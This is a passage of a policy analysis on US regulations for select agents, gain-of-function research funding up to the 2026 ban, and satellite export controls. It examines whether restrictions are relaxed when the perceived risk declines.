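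Two decisions about Tier 1 in the 2024 rules are better evidence of asymmetry than the dates. CDC had proposed moving the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1 while keeping the toxin in it. Nine of the 14 comments supported the change. CDC agreed that the bacteria "do not meet the standard of Tier 1" but kept them there because, it said, laboratories and inspectors would struggle to apply different rules to the bacteria and the toxin.

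CDC also proposed moving Nipah virus up to Tier 1. Nine of the ten comments opposed the change, most of them citing insufficient justification, but CDC went ahead. APHIS had forgotten to propose the same change for its own list but still made it in the final rule.

The agency does not have to follow the majority of comments, and each decision makes sense on its own. CDC estimates that Nipah kills at least 40% of the people it infects, and all eight institutions registered for it already met the Tier 1 standards for other agents, so the change required almost nothing new of them. The botulism bacteria are awkward to separate from their toxin. But the botulism decision fits the definition of a ratchet about as closely as a real case can, because the agency found that the risk did not justify the restriction but kept it for administrative convenience.

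### Exclusions and toxin limits

The agencies can also relax the rules without removing an agent from the list, by excluding a weak strain from regulation. In 2012 APHIS excluded the less harmful strains of avian influenza and Newcastle disease viruses, and CDC excluded the West African type of monkeypox virus, which was much milder than the Congo Basin type and had no recorded human deaths at that time.

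An exclusion of this kind helps only laboratories that can prove which strain they have. When monkeypox spread around the world in 2022, common tests could not distinguish the types, so the programme advised laboratories to treat any sample of unknown type as a select agent. The West African type caused that outbreak, yet CDC kept its exclusion in 2024 under the new name, clade II. The outbreak spread through ordinary contact between people, so it does not show that excluding laboratory stocks was a mistake.

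A strain can stay on the list even when the agencies consider it weak. APHIS wrote in its March 2020 notice that the Pasteur strain of anthrax had low virulence and posed little economic or animal health risk. CDC had considered removing the strain in 2015 and proposed doing so in 2016. After critical comments, both agencies decided in 2024 to keep it.

In 2012 CDC narrowed the entry for conotoxins, which come from the venom of marine snails. Commenters had pointed out that the word covers several hundred thousand compounds, most of them harmless to people and one of them an approved painkiller. CDC kept only a small group of paralysing conotoxins on the list. As with other listed toxins, a scientist may hold a small amount of these without registering, in this case up to 100 milligrams.

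It raised that limit to 200 milligrams in the 2024 rule. The Department of Homeland Security had modelled attacks in which people inhaled or swallowed various toxins, and CDC found that conotoxins were about as lethal as other toxins with much higher limits. All eight comments supported the change. Only four registered institutions worked with these toxins.

A toxin does not multiply, so the harm from an attack depends on how much the attacker has, and a model can estimate it. Toxin limits are one of the few rules against deliberate misuse that the government has adjusted by estimating what the misuse would take. Models of attacks depend heavily on their assumptions, but they give the agency a definite estimate to revise. Living pathogens have no equivalent limit, because a thief with a single vial could grow more.

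### What listing costs research

In its December 2024 announcement, APHIS said the regulations are effective at keeping the public safe but acknowledged that they limit the amount and types of research on treatments and countermeasures. The final rule describes the effects on *Brucella* research. Scientists could not in practice run vaccine trials in which healthy animals catch the disease from infected ones, and they had difficulty studying large animals at all. Few couriers would carry the samples, and the resulting high prices discouraged laboratories from sharing them.

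These claims are plausible, but APHIS made them while explaining why it wanted to lift the restriction, and it does not count the studies that never took place. As a precedent, it says that research on valley fever increased after *Coccidioides* left the list in 2012, but it gives no figures and no comparison with a disease that stayed listed. APHIS also says that climate change is contributing to valley fever in California, which could have attracted researchers even without the delisting.

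APHIS also claims that very few laboratories had the resources to study *Brucella*. But according to CDC, 112 of the 236 registered institutions had *Brucella* on their registrations, though some of them presumably held it only for diagnosis or reference.

The same figures show that removing one agent does little for laboratories already in the programme. Only three of the 112 institutions were registered for *Brucella* alone and could therefore leave. The other 109 remain registered for other agents, and CDC expected no change in their costs. The removal mainly helps laboratories outside the programme, which can now start work on *Brucella* without the $29,000 registration. They still need a $150 permit from APHIS to move the bacteria.

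Adding an agent to the list can do damage that removing it later does not repair. When CDC listed the SARS virus in 2012, it identified 38 unregistered institutions that might hold the virus or its genetic material. They could register, transfer their samples to a registered laboratory, or destroy them. Akst reported at the time in *Cranking Up Biosecurity* that the change could hamper research. If a laboratory destroys its samples and moves on to other work, taking the agent off the list later does not restore the samples or the research it gave up.

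### Whether the list was right all along

A review can work well and still remove little, because diseases such as plague and smallpox remain dangerous and a sound list would survive most reviews nearly unchanged. The agencies have also left off some agents that they considered adding. In 2020 CDC asked about listing four hantaviruses, which cause severe disease in people, and in 2024 it declined because they seldom pass directly from person to person and are difficult to grow. Agencies may also remove an agent for reasons other than a lower estimate of its danger. In an early biennial review, APHIS proposed to drop the bacterium that causes citrus greening because the disease had already reached Florida, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by spreading it.

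The agents that the agencies themselves wanted to remove are the fairest test, because the government had already judged their risk too low to justify listing. Of the agents in CDC's 2016 proposal, the three *Brucella* species came off the list nine years later, for reasons that were mostly known in 2016. The Q fever and typhus bacteria and the Pasteur strain of anthrax are still listed, and the agencies seem to have changed their minds about these three, perhaps correctly. Q fever, for example, rarely kills, but its bacterium is hardy, infects at extremely low doses and was once a weapon intended to incapacitate large numbers of people.

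On this evidence, restrictions sometimes persist after risk proves lower, but only in limited cases, such as the long delay in removing *Brucella* and the tier assigned to the botulism bacteria. This pattern does not explain why most of the list stays as it is. Delay can still do great harm. While *Brucella* remained listed, the restrictions made it harder to develop the livestock and wildlife vaccines that would have reduced the disease.

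The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced that further rules on biosafety and security were to come. The federal gain-of-function policy of 2026 leaves the select agent regulations in place. If the agencies keep to the statutory interval, they will next review and republish the list by December 2026.

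## Gain-of-function research: a temporary pause and the rules that followed

Federal policies on what researchers may do to dangerous pathogens have changed far more often than the select agent list, which controls who may hold them. Since 2014 the government has paused funding for the riskiest experiments, resumed it, written a broader policy, suspended the work again and then banned federal funding for it.

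Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. Most of it is routine. In ordinary molecular biology, the phrase covers standard ways of altering an organism to learn what its genes do (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*). The dispute is about a much smaller set of experiments that make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new hosts.

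### The ferret experiments and the 2014 pause

The dispute began in late 2011 over two teams that had engineered forms of H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. In nature H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. The researchers hoped to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that someone would copy the method. Three senior NIH officials defended the work in a newspaper article, "A flu risk worth taking". The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing opponent of the work, attacks the article in an essay (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*).

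In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium, which ended up lasting a year. They ended it saying that governments had had time to consider the rules, although nobody had shown that the viruses were less dangerous than people feared.

In October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. Agencies could exempt urgent work, and NIH let some of the affected projects continue. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy.

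The pause may not have stopped some of the work that worried critics most. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) reports that NIH kept funding gain-of-function experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology throughout the pause. NIH officials later denied that those experiments met the definition of gain-of-function research.

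### What ended the pause

The government hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Wain-Hobson complains that its report dealt mainly with biological risks and that nobody ever weighed them against the supposed benefits. The government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity used the study in its own report of May 2016. The board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments was risky enough to need extra oversight, and that existing policies did not fully cover that subset.

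The board thus found lower risk for most of the field, but it wanted closer scrutiny of the experiments that had caused the alarm. White House guidance in January 2017 allowed a department to resume funding once it adopted a suitable review process. The federal health department, HHS, finished its process that December, and NIH lifted the pause. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) describes the new process as an extra layer of review before the final funding decision.

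So the pause ended because a review process was ready. The board's finding helped determine which experiments would face review, but not when the pause would end. The pause lasted nineteen months after the board's report, including eleven months after the White House had said what a department needed to do. The researchers whose projects were on hold could do nothing to speed this up.

When the government lifted the pause in 2017, it also put a review framework in place. A laboratory that wanted to enhance a flu virus could again get federal money if it passed review. But the framework applied to any pathogen that might cause a pandemic once enhanced, so researchers working on such pathogens outside the three groups covered by the pause now faced a new review.

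According to Britschgi, the HHS panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. That could mean few dangerous experiments existed, or that few of them reached the panel. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it, and the panel never saw the Wuhan experiments. The small number of reviews is therefore poor evidence that the risk was low.

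### A policy replaced before it was tried

In May 2024 the Biden administration tried to fix the referral problem and merge three overlapping policies. Two, from 2012 and 2014, dealt with "dual use research of concern", legitimate work that someone could easily misuse. The third was the 2017 framework. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced all three, covered more agents and toxins, and gave institutions until May 6, 2025, to prepare.

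One of its guiding principles was that the degree of oversight should match the risks reviewers had identified. Another was that any oversight process should be evaluated periodically for its effectiveness, its effect on research and its ability to handle emerging risks. Neither principle required anyone to relax a rule, but an official could have cited both to argue that a requirement's burdens outweighed its benefits.

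The people who would have had to apply the policy found it confusing. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days. The participants supported the policy's aims but complained of undefined terms, missing guidance and unfunded work, and one said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". They also worried that rules limited to federally funded research would push some experiments into less regulated places. The organisers recruited through professional networks, so the group may not represent all institutions, but its complaints were specific enough that the government could have acted on them. In January 2025, NIH was still advising institutions to start training staff for the new rules.

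President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. Gillum and colleagues write that the order rescinded the policy, while Britschgi writes that the government suspended it in January. In both accounts, the government set the policy aside before learning how it worked in practice.

### The 2025 suspension

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research broadly, as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more transmissible or more able to cause disease. Two days later NIH said it would not consider new awards for such work. Its next notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on June 18, covered projects that already had funding. According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, NIH would terminate support for projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate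 oversight. It would suspend all other projects that met the definition "at least until implementation" of the new policy that the order called for.

NIH announced in July 2025 that it was suspending 40 projects. Britschgi reports that the choice of projects pleased almost nobody. Many of the 40 involved bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has campaigned against gain-of-function research for years, accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by failing to report their own projects. He counted dozens of continuing studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses that in his view met the definition. If he is right, NIH suspended some low-risk research while allowing some dangerous research to continue.

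The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) missed its September 2, 2025, deadline for issuing the permanent policy, as well as an August deadline for revised rules on synthetic DNA. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH until August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. The internal arguments he had heard were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The policy appeared on July 28, 2026, nearly eleven months late.

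The suspension would last at least until the new policy was in place, so each month of delay prolonged it for the researchers on NIH's list. Opponents of gain-of-function research were also unhappy, because the list had never included the projects they most wanted to stop.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

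- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules;
- defeating useful immunity or a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or preventive measures, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
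- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the experiment must be one that could have "significant negative societal consequences". This condition largely determines which experiments the policy covers. A scientist who adapts a human virus to mice in order to test a vaccine has changed which hosts it can infect, but the work is permissible if it is not expected to have serious public consequences. The policy's examples of such consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity, but it gives no numbers for them.

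The policy puts "potential" dangerous research, which could result in one of the seven outcomes, in a category below the ban. Agencies may fund it only after a new review body makes a recommendation, to ensure that the project does not cross into the prohibited category. Whether a project is banned or reviewed therefore depends on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes or "could potentially" result in one. The drafting makes this harder to follow, because every project allowed after review must have a risk mitigation plan, yet the policy's definition of such a plan excludes plans for carrying out potential dangerous research.

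Earlier policies relied heavily on lists of agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update for a federation of scientific societies, describes the change as a move to an approach based on the consequences of the research. A list can omit a new pathogen, as the 2014 pause would have omitted anything outside its three groups of viruses, and it covers harmless work on a listed agent. But an agency can delete an entry from a list, and researchers can collect evidence about a single entry, as they did for *Brucella*. The new test has no comparable entries to remove. A reviewer who learns that a kind of experiment is safer than people assumed can approve the next one, and could do so faster than an agency could change a list, but the next reviewer would be free to disagree.

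The review body is supposed to be independent, but the funding agencies set it up and make the final funding decisions. Its members will include government officials and outside experts, none of whom may have conflicts of interest. It should report on a project within 90 days where practicable. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous, which partly fixes the weakness of the 2017 framework. Emergency and national security cases get a 30-day review. The 2024 policy included a waiver for urgent research, but the new policy offers only this faster review, with no waiver for prohibited work.

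A scientist whose funded project might meet the policy's definition of dangerous research must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report such work, both scientist and institution can lose their current grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding, whereas flagging a harmless project only delays it. Many researchers will therefore probably flag too much or avoid the subject altogether, so the policy may restrict more research than its text requires.

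Privately funded work remains outside the ban, and so does purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Institutions that take federal money must still check all their life sciences research against the definitions and report risky privately funded projects each year. According to the policy, stopping every American organisation from doing or funding such work would take a new statute.

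### When the suspension ends and what a review must consider

The new policy did not release the projects that NIH suspended in 2025. The suspension continues until departments and agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. The policy's deadlines, counted from July 20, fall on these dates:

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | The single federal review body |
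| November 17, 2026 | Guidance for research institutions; the list of foreign entities of concern |
| January 16, 2027 | Each department's own guidance; review committees at institutions; new terms in grants and contracts |

As of October 7, 2026, none of these dates has arrived. In September NIH still described the flagged projects as paused. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the expected implementation date, which fits the 120 days that NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) allows for guidance. But the policy elsewhere allows departments 180 days for their own guidance, and on that reading the suspension could run until mid-January 2027 without anyone missing a deadline. If officials are late again, no provision ends the suspension automatically.

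Not every project will resume when the suspension ends. NIH will then process the flagged projects under the new rules. Those that meet the definition of dangerous research will permanently lose federal support, and those classed as potential dangerous research will have to go through review. An institution must also have its own procedures before it can submit potential dangerous research to an agency, and it has until January to set up the committee that would apply them.

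The permanent policy has no sunset clause, but OSTP must review it at least every four years and update it "as necessary". In these reviews, OSTP must consider "new risks arising from emerging scientific and technological advances" and any difficulties in implementation. The review clause does not mention risks that turned out smaller than expected, or research the policy has prevented. The 2024 principles did include the effect on research.

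The policy can be loosened. OSTP may make any update it considers necessary, and an excessive burden on laboratories could count as an implementation difficulty. Funding agencies must also report each year on reviewed research, and their reports may recommend changes in how officials assess risks and benefits. Since the ban is a funding condition, OSTP could narrow it quickly. But the policy specifies no evidence that would trigger a change. A virologist with good evidence that one of the seven outcomes is too broad can write to OSTP, but OSTP has no duty to reply. Under NIH's 1978 procedure for recombinant DNA, by contrast, anyone could propose an amendment and expect a public vote.

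The ban also limits the evidence available to a future review. Federally funded scientists can still study laboratory accidents, wild viruses and weakened strains, but they cannot repeat the restricted experiments under better containment to find out whether the benefits were real.

### The case for the ban and the objections to it

Supporters of the restrictions argue that the experiments offer little protection and carry a small chance of catastrophe. When Trump signed the 2025 order, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that such research does not protect people from pandemics and might cause one by accident. He later wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026),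 welcomes a ban that covers the resurrection of the 1918 flu virus and experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

Wain-Hobson's main scientific argument is that the ferret work was meant to help the world prepare for the next pandemic, and that pandemic came from a coronavirus. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promised a forecast, but a single pandemic from another family of viruses isn't enough to tell whether the work helped vaccine designers or the people who monitor bird flu.

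A better argument for the ban is that safer alternatives may exist. Gillum and colleagues cite work by Lipsitch and Galvani suggesting that scientists could get many of the claimed benefits in other ways, for example by using less hazardous substitutes for the dangerous virus. If so, the ban sacrifices little. Virologists reply that substitutes often fail to reproduce how a dangerous virus infects, persists or provokes an immune response. Who is right probably depends on the experiment, which favours reviewing cases individually over banning a whole category. But the philosopher Nicholas Evans argues that no safeguard can fully allow for human error in a high-containment laboratory. Even a very low rate of error matters for an experiment that could start a pandemic.

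The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. It warned that shutting down these broad categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, which partly answers the objection, but the exemption is less useful to a scientist whose basic research might lead to a vaccine years later.

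In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran raised a different concern, asking what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The 2017 framework had one such gap, because an agency could avoid review by not referring a project. This gap is a better reason for an outside check on referrals than for a ban.

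The most widely supported objection concerns the policy's wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) summarises a news report in which even some scientists who favour tighter rules feared that the vague language would complicate decisions about what the government will fund. The biosafety officers in Reno had made much the same complaint about the previous policy. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt transparent criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous. Such criteria would also make the policy easier to relax, because a researcher would know which estimate to challenge. The guidance due in November could provide these criteria.

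### Ratchet, politics or changed beliefs

The rules seem to have expanded to cover more research without later narrowing, but what happens to the riskiest experiments fits this pattern of one-way tightening much less well.

| Date | Rule | Agents covered | The riskiest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new funding, with exemptions |
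| December 2017 | HHS framework | Potential pandemic pathogens | Funding possible after review |
| May 2024 | Unified policy, never tried | A wider set of agents and toxins | Funding possible after review |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Funding suspended or terminated |
| July 2026 | Permanent policy | Any biological agent or toxin | Funding banned |

The scope of the rules grew at every step, even when the pause ended. But cases where perceived risk fell and the restriction stayed are hard to find. The closest is from 2016, when the advisory board found that most gain-of-function work was not especially risky, but the framework that followed did focus on the small subset that was. The 2025 suspension of low-risk bacterial and fungal projects looks more like the result of a rule that was too broad from the start.

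Party politics explains when the rules changed better than it explains whether they were tightened or loosened. The Obama administration imposed the pause and wrote the guidance for ending it, and the first Trump administration lifted it. The Biden administration then expanded oversight, and the second Trump administration went further. Each party has both tightened and loosened the rules, and Trump was president both when funding returned in 2017 and when the ban was imposed. A change of government does seem to best explain why the 2024 policy ended just before anyone could test it.

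COVID-19 is probably why both parties moved towards tighter rules after 2020. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., have both asserted that gain-of-function research created the virus. Its origin is still disputed, but even people who don't accept their account could reasonably have become more worried about laboratory accidents after seeing what a pandemic does. However, the pandemic does not show how dangerous the restricted experiments are, and the government has not published a measurement of that danger to support the ban.

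Strong evidence that COVID-19 began in wildlife would weaken one of the main reasons the policy's sponsors gave for acting, although the risk of some other laboratory accident would remain. OSTP could reconsider the ban at once, but would have no duty to do so until July 2030.

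## Satellites and the US Export Control Reform Initiative

A 1998 statute required the US government to control exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons, so the White House could not loosen the controls without Congress. Officials eventually concluded that many of these satellites did not need such strict treatment, but the restriction lasted more than fifteen years. By contrast, the White House can narrow its 2026 ban on gain-of-function funding without asking Congress.

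### The two control lists

The United States controls most sensitive exports through two lists. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List, which mainly covers dual-use goods and technology, those with both civilian and military uses. Commerce has used its list to control satellites, encryption products, laboratory equipment and AI models.

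Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a solar panel for a commercial communications satellite to a satellite builder in France. The table shows how the two lists would treat the sale, based on the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020).

| Question for the exporter | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
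| Why is the panel on the list? | Traditionally, because someone designed or modified it for a listed item | Usually because of its technical performance |
| Does the sale to France need a licence? | Almost always | Often not, under an exception for 36 countries |
| Can the French builder sell the finished satellite to Brazil? | Only with American permission, because the panel is inside it | Usually, if controlled American content is no more than 25% of its value |

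A company that makes anything on the Munitions List must also register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even if it exports nothing. The last row of the table probably matters most to foreign customers. Under the Munitions List, a satellite with even one American part needs US government approval for every later sale.

### From a failed launch to a statute

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket exploded while launching a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so Loral led a review committee that included Hughes, another American satellite maker. Loral later admitted that the committee had given its report to the Chinese before consulting the State Department.

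*China* (Kan 2002), a chronology written for Congress, describes the dispute that followed. Loral maintained that the committee had only agreed with the Chinese that a solder joint was defective. A classified Defense Department study reportedly concluded in 1997 that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles. The concern was plausible, since China had developed its first Long March rockets from missiles. The CIA compared 11 technologies in space rockets and long-range missiles and found that six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. But the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific said any help connected with satellite launches had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally".

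The affair became public in April 1998 and turned into a political scandal. Loral's chairman had reportedly been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, and in February 1998 President Clinton had cleared another Loral satellite for export to China. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the chairman had corruptly influenced Clinton. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to create an investigative committee under Representative Christopher Cox.

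Clinton signed the statute imposing the restriction on October 17, 1998, before Congress's Cox committee had finished its investigation. The committee did not approve its report until December 30, so the dates don't fit the Congressional Research Service's account of the statute as a response to the committee's revelations.

Section 1513 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved all satellites and related items from the Commerce list to the Munitions List, effective March 15, 1999. The Department of State's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) implemented the change, which covered even scientific and research satellites and their parts. The alleged harm had come from engineers advising China about a rocket, but the statute restricted hardware sales to all foreign buyers, including NATO allies.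 The restriction on sales to allies was precautionary, since the scandal had produced no evidence that those sales were dangerous.

Section 1514 dealt more directly with the problem by requiring Defense Department monitors at most foreign launches and a State Department licence for any crash investigation. State noted in its 1999 rule that the licence requirement had long existed, so Loral may have broken the law as it already stood. The company paid a $14 million civil fine in 2002 without admitting the charges. Oversight also had a gap. After another Long March failure in 1995, a single Commerce official cleared Hughes's analysis for release to the Chinese without consulting State or Defense.

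Before 1998, presidents could move satellites between the lists. A review ordered by President George H. W. Bush in 1990 sent the less sensitive ones to Commerce, and Clinton sent the remaining commercial communications satellites there in 1996. The 1998 law ended this power, and its satellite provisions had no end date or required review. Congress foresaw delays, since it asked State for ways to speed up licensing, but it made no provision for the technology becoming commonplace.

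### The Section 1248 report

More than a decade later, Congress used section 1248 of the defence authorization act for 2010 to order the Defense and State departments to assess the risk of taking satellites off the Munitions List. An interim report in May 2011 found that the risk of taking commercial communications satellites off the list was manageable, according to Space Daily's *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy* (2011). The departments' final report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), reached Congress on April 18, 2012. A Defense official quoted in *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls* said the reviewers had gone "item by item, technology by technology".

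The departments recommended moving three groups of items to the Commerce list: communications satellites without classified components, remote-sensing satellites below certain performance thresholds, and most of the parts for both. Ordinary optical imaging satellites, for example, would stay on the Munitions List if their aperture was larger than 0.35 metres.

They found that a country with little experience in space could use these satellites for basic military communications, imaging or jamming. But the Munitions List did little to prevent this, because such a country could buy equivalent satellites from suppliers outside the United States. This means that the rule no longer reduced the risk much, not quite that the risk had fallen. Relaxing a rule that has little effect can be justified even when the danger is unchanged.

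The old controls still worked where American technology was harder to replace. China had recently tried to buy a complete group of European imaging satellites, and American re-export rules blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology. The departments proposed to keep that technology on the Munitions List.

Their strongest evidence of wasted effort came from licence applications. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and another 4% with conditions. It denied or returned 0.3%, about six applications, for lack of information. Companies may not apply for sales they expect the government to refuse, which can inflate the approval rate. But few American companies would have expected a refusal for a routine sale to Germany, so most of this licensing probably added time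 and cost without changing which sales went ahead.

The departments had an interest in the result. The Obama administration had already begun a wider reform of export controls, and the departments mainly recommended giving the president back the power Congress had taken away in 1998. But the reviewers included the agencies that run and use American spy satellites, which would have had good reason to object if the proposal threatened their advantage. This makes the assessment more credible than an industry study would have been.

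### The 2013 law and the 2014 rule

President Obama signed the law that removed the 1998 requirement on January 2, 2013. The law let the president decide which items still belonged on the Munitions List, but did not itself remove any satellites from it. After the president decided, State and Commerce still had to rewrite their regulations.

| Step | Date | Time since the restriction took effect |
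|---|---|---|
| Satellites move to the Munitions List | March 15, 1999 | |
| Interim assessment | May 2011 | 12 years 2 months |
| Section 1248 report | April 18, 2012 | 13 years 1 month |
| Law returns discretion to the president | January 2, 2013 | 13 years 10 months |
| Proposed rules | May 24, 2013 | 14 years 2 months |
| Most of the changes take effect | November 10, 2014 | 15 years 8 months |

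The relaxation came almost sixteen years after the restriction, about three and a half years after the first favourable assessment and just under two years and seven months after the final one. The Congressional Research Service dates the move of communications satellites to January 2017, but under the regulations it took effect in November 2014. Congress acted less than nine months after the final assessment. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody had a duty to ask whether the controls were still useful.

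The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) made the change on the Commerce side. The bureau, which runs the Commerce list, had already taken 38 comments on a proposal. It then issued an interim final rule, which relaxed most controls before the bureau had settled harder questions such as the thresholds for imaging satellites. CDC later used the same type of rule to restrict the chimeric SARS viruses. Commerce also counted the 2014 rule as part of its retrospective review of existing regulations, although it could not have moved the satellites through that review without the new law.

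Controls became lighter for most companies, but some had to deal with both State and Commerce because they made items on each department's list. Exporters also had to reclassify their products and learn Commerce's procedures, as the law firm Wiley noted in *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites*. The bureau gave most exporters six months to prepare, but the change for makers of radiation-hardened chips took effect sooner, on June 27, 2014.

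These changes did not help companies that wanted to sell to China. Wolf (2014) told industry in *Space Export Controls Update* that the 2013 law banned exports of satellites and related items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The law also banned launches in those countries, although a president may waive the prohibition in the national interest after notifying Congress. The 25% allowance does not apply to China either, so a European satellite containing a single specially designed American connector would still need a licence. When a commenter asked the bureau to extend the allowance to China, the bureau replied that the law did not permit this and that it would have refused anyway.

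### How much business the controls cost

American satellite makers blamed the controls for delays and lost sales. *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012), a Law360 article by lawyers, claims that the controls "drastically eroded" the American share of the world satellite market after 1999, but its opening gives no figure for this.

Even an exact figure for the lost market share would not show how much of the loss the controls caused. The Departments of Defense and State found that other countries had become more proficient in space technology over the previous fifteen years, so American companies would probably have lost some business anyway. Sanctions imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown also blocked the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets without a presidential waiver. To separate these causes, an economist would have to compare American market share before and after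 1999, and compare controlled parts with similar aerospace parts that stayed on the Commerce list.

How the controls reduced sales is better established than by how much. Foreign manufacturers began designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", meaning that a buyer would never need permission from the State Department. The Departments of Defense and State made the same point as the industry, which had an obvious reason to complain, and they also saw a security problem. When foreign builders stop buying American parts, the US government learns less about what other countries are putting into space. The White House also warned of unintended harm to the industry's suppliers. Small American firms that sold components to foreign builders were especially exposed, because a cheap part could bring an expensive satellite under American control.

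Some of this damage probably outlasted the rule. A European builder that has paid to develop and test its own replacement for an American part has little reason to switch back when the licence requirement disappears.

### The wider Initiative

Satellites were one part of the Export Control Reform Initiative, which began with a review ordered by President Obama in August 2009. Its supporters wanted "higher fences around fewer items," meaning strict control of the technology that gave the American military a real advantage and lighter control of everything else. In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a single licensing agency, control list, enforcement coordination body and computer system.

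Most of the work went into revising the lists. Much of the Munitions List consisted of catch-all entries covering any part "specifically designed or modified" for a military item. A bracket resized to fit a fighter jet could need the same kind of licence as the jet's radar. Reviewers tried to replace these entries with a "positive list", which names items or sets measurable limits such as speed, wavelength or accuracy. Anything that did not match an entry would move to the Commerce list or lose its special controls.

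The Munitions List has 21 categories. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies had finished moving items out of 15 of them, including the one for biological agents, and published final rules for the three covering firearms, artillery and ammunition in January 2020. The State Department also created a category for gas turbine engines, bringing the number of revised or new categories to 19. The other two cover classified articles and items that fit no other category, so a positive list would not suit them.

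This count overstates how much the rules loosened, because many of the items moved into a "600 series" on the Commerce list. These items still need a licence for export to every country except Canada unless an exception applies, and the government generally denies exports to countries under an American or United Nations arms embargo. Reviewers also kept the catch-all phrase "specially designed" because they could not name every part, and they wrote a two-step test for it. The first step covers any part made for a listed item, and the second exempts screws, bolts and parts that have ordinary uses. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of the work, conceded that the concept was "inherently difficult to apply in reality".

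The new system included one restriction that ends by default. Commerce can control an emerging technology immediately, before it appears on any list. After a year, the item drops to the lowest level of control unless the government writes a permanent entry or extends the temporary one. Commerce can extend it for two more years if it has asked other countries to adopt the same control, and beyond that only if a senior official finds that national security or foreign policy requires it. Officials who want to keep the restriction therefore have to act, whereas the 1998 statute put that burden on those who wanted its restrictions removed.

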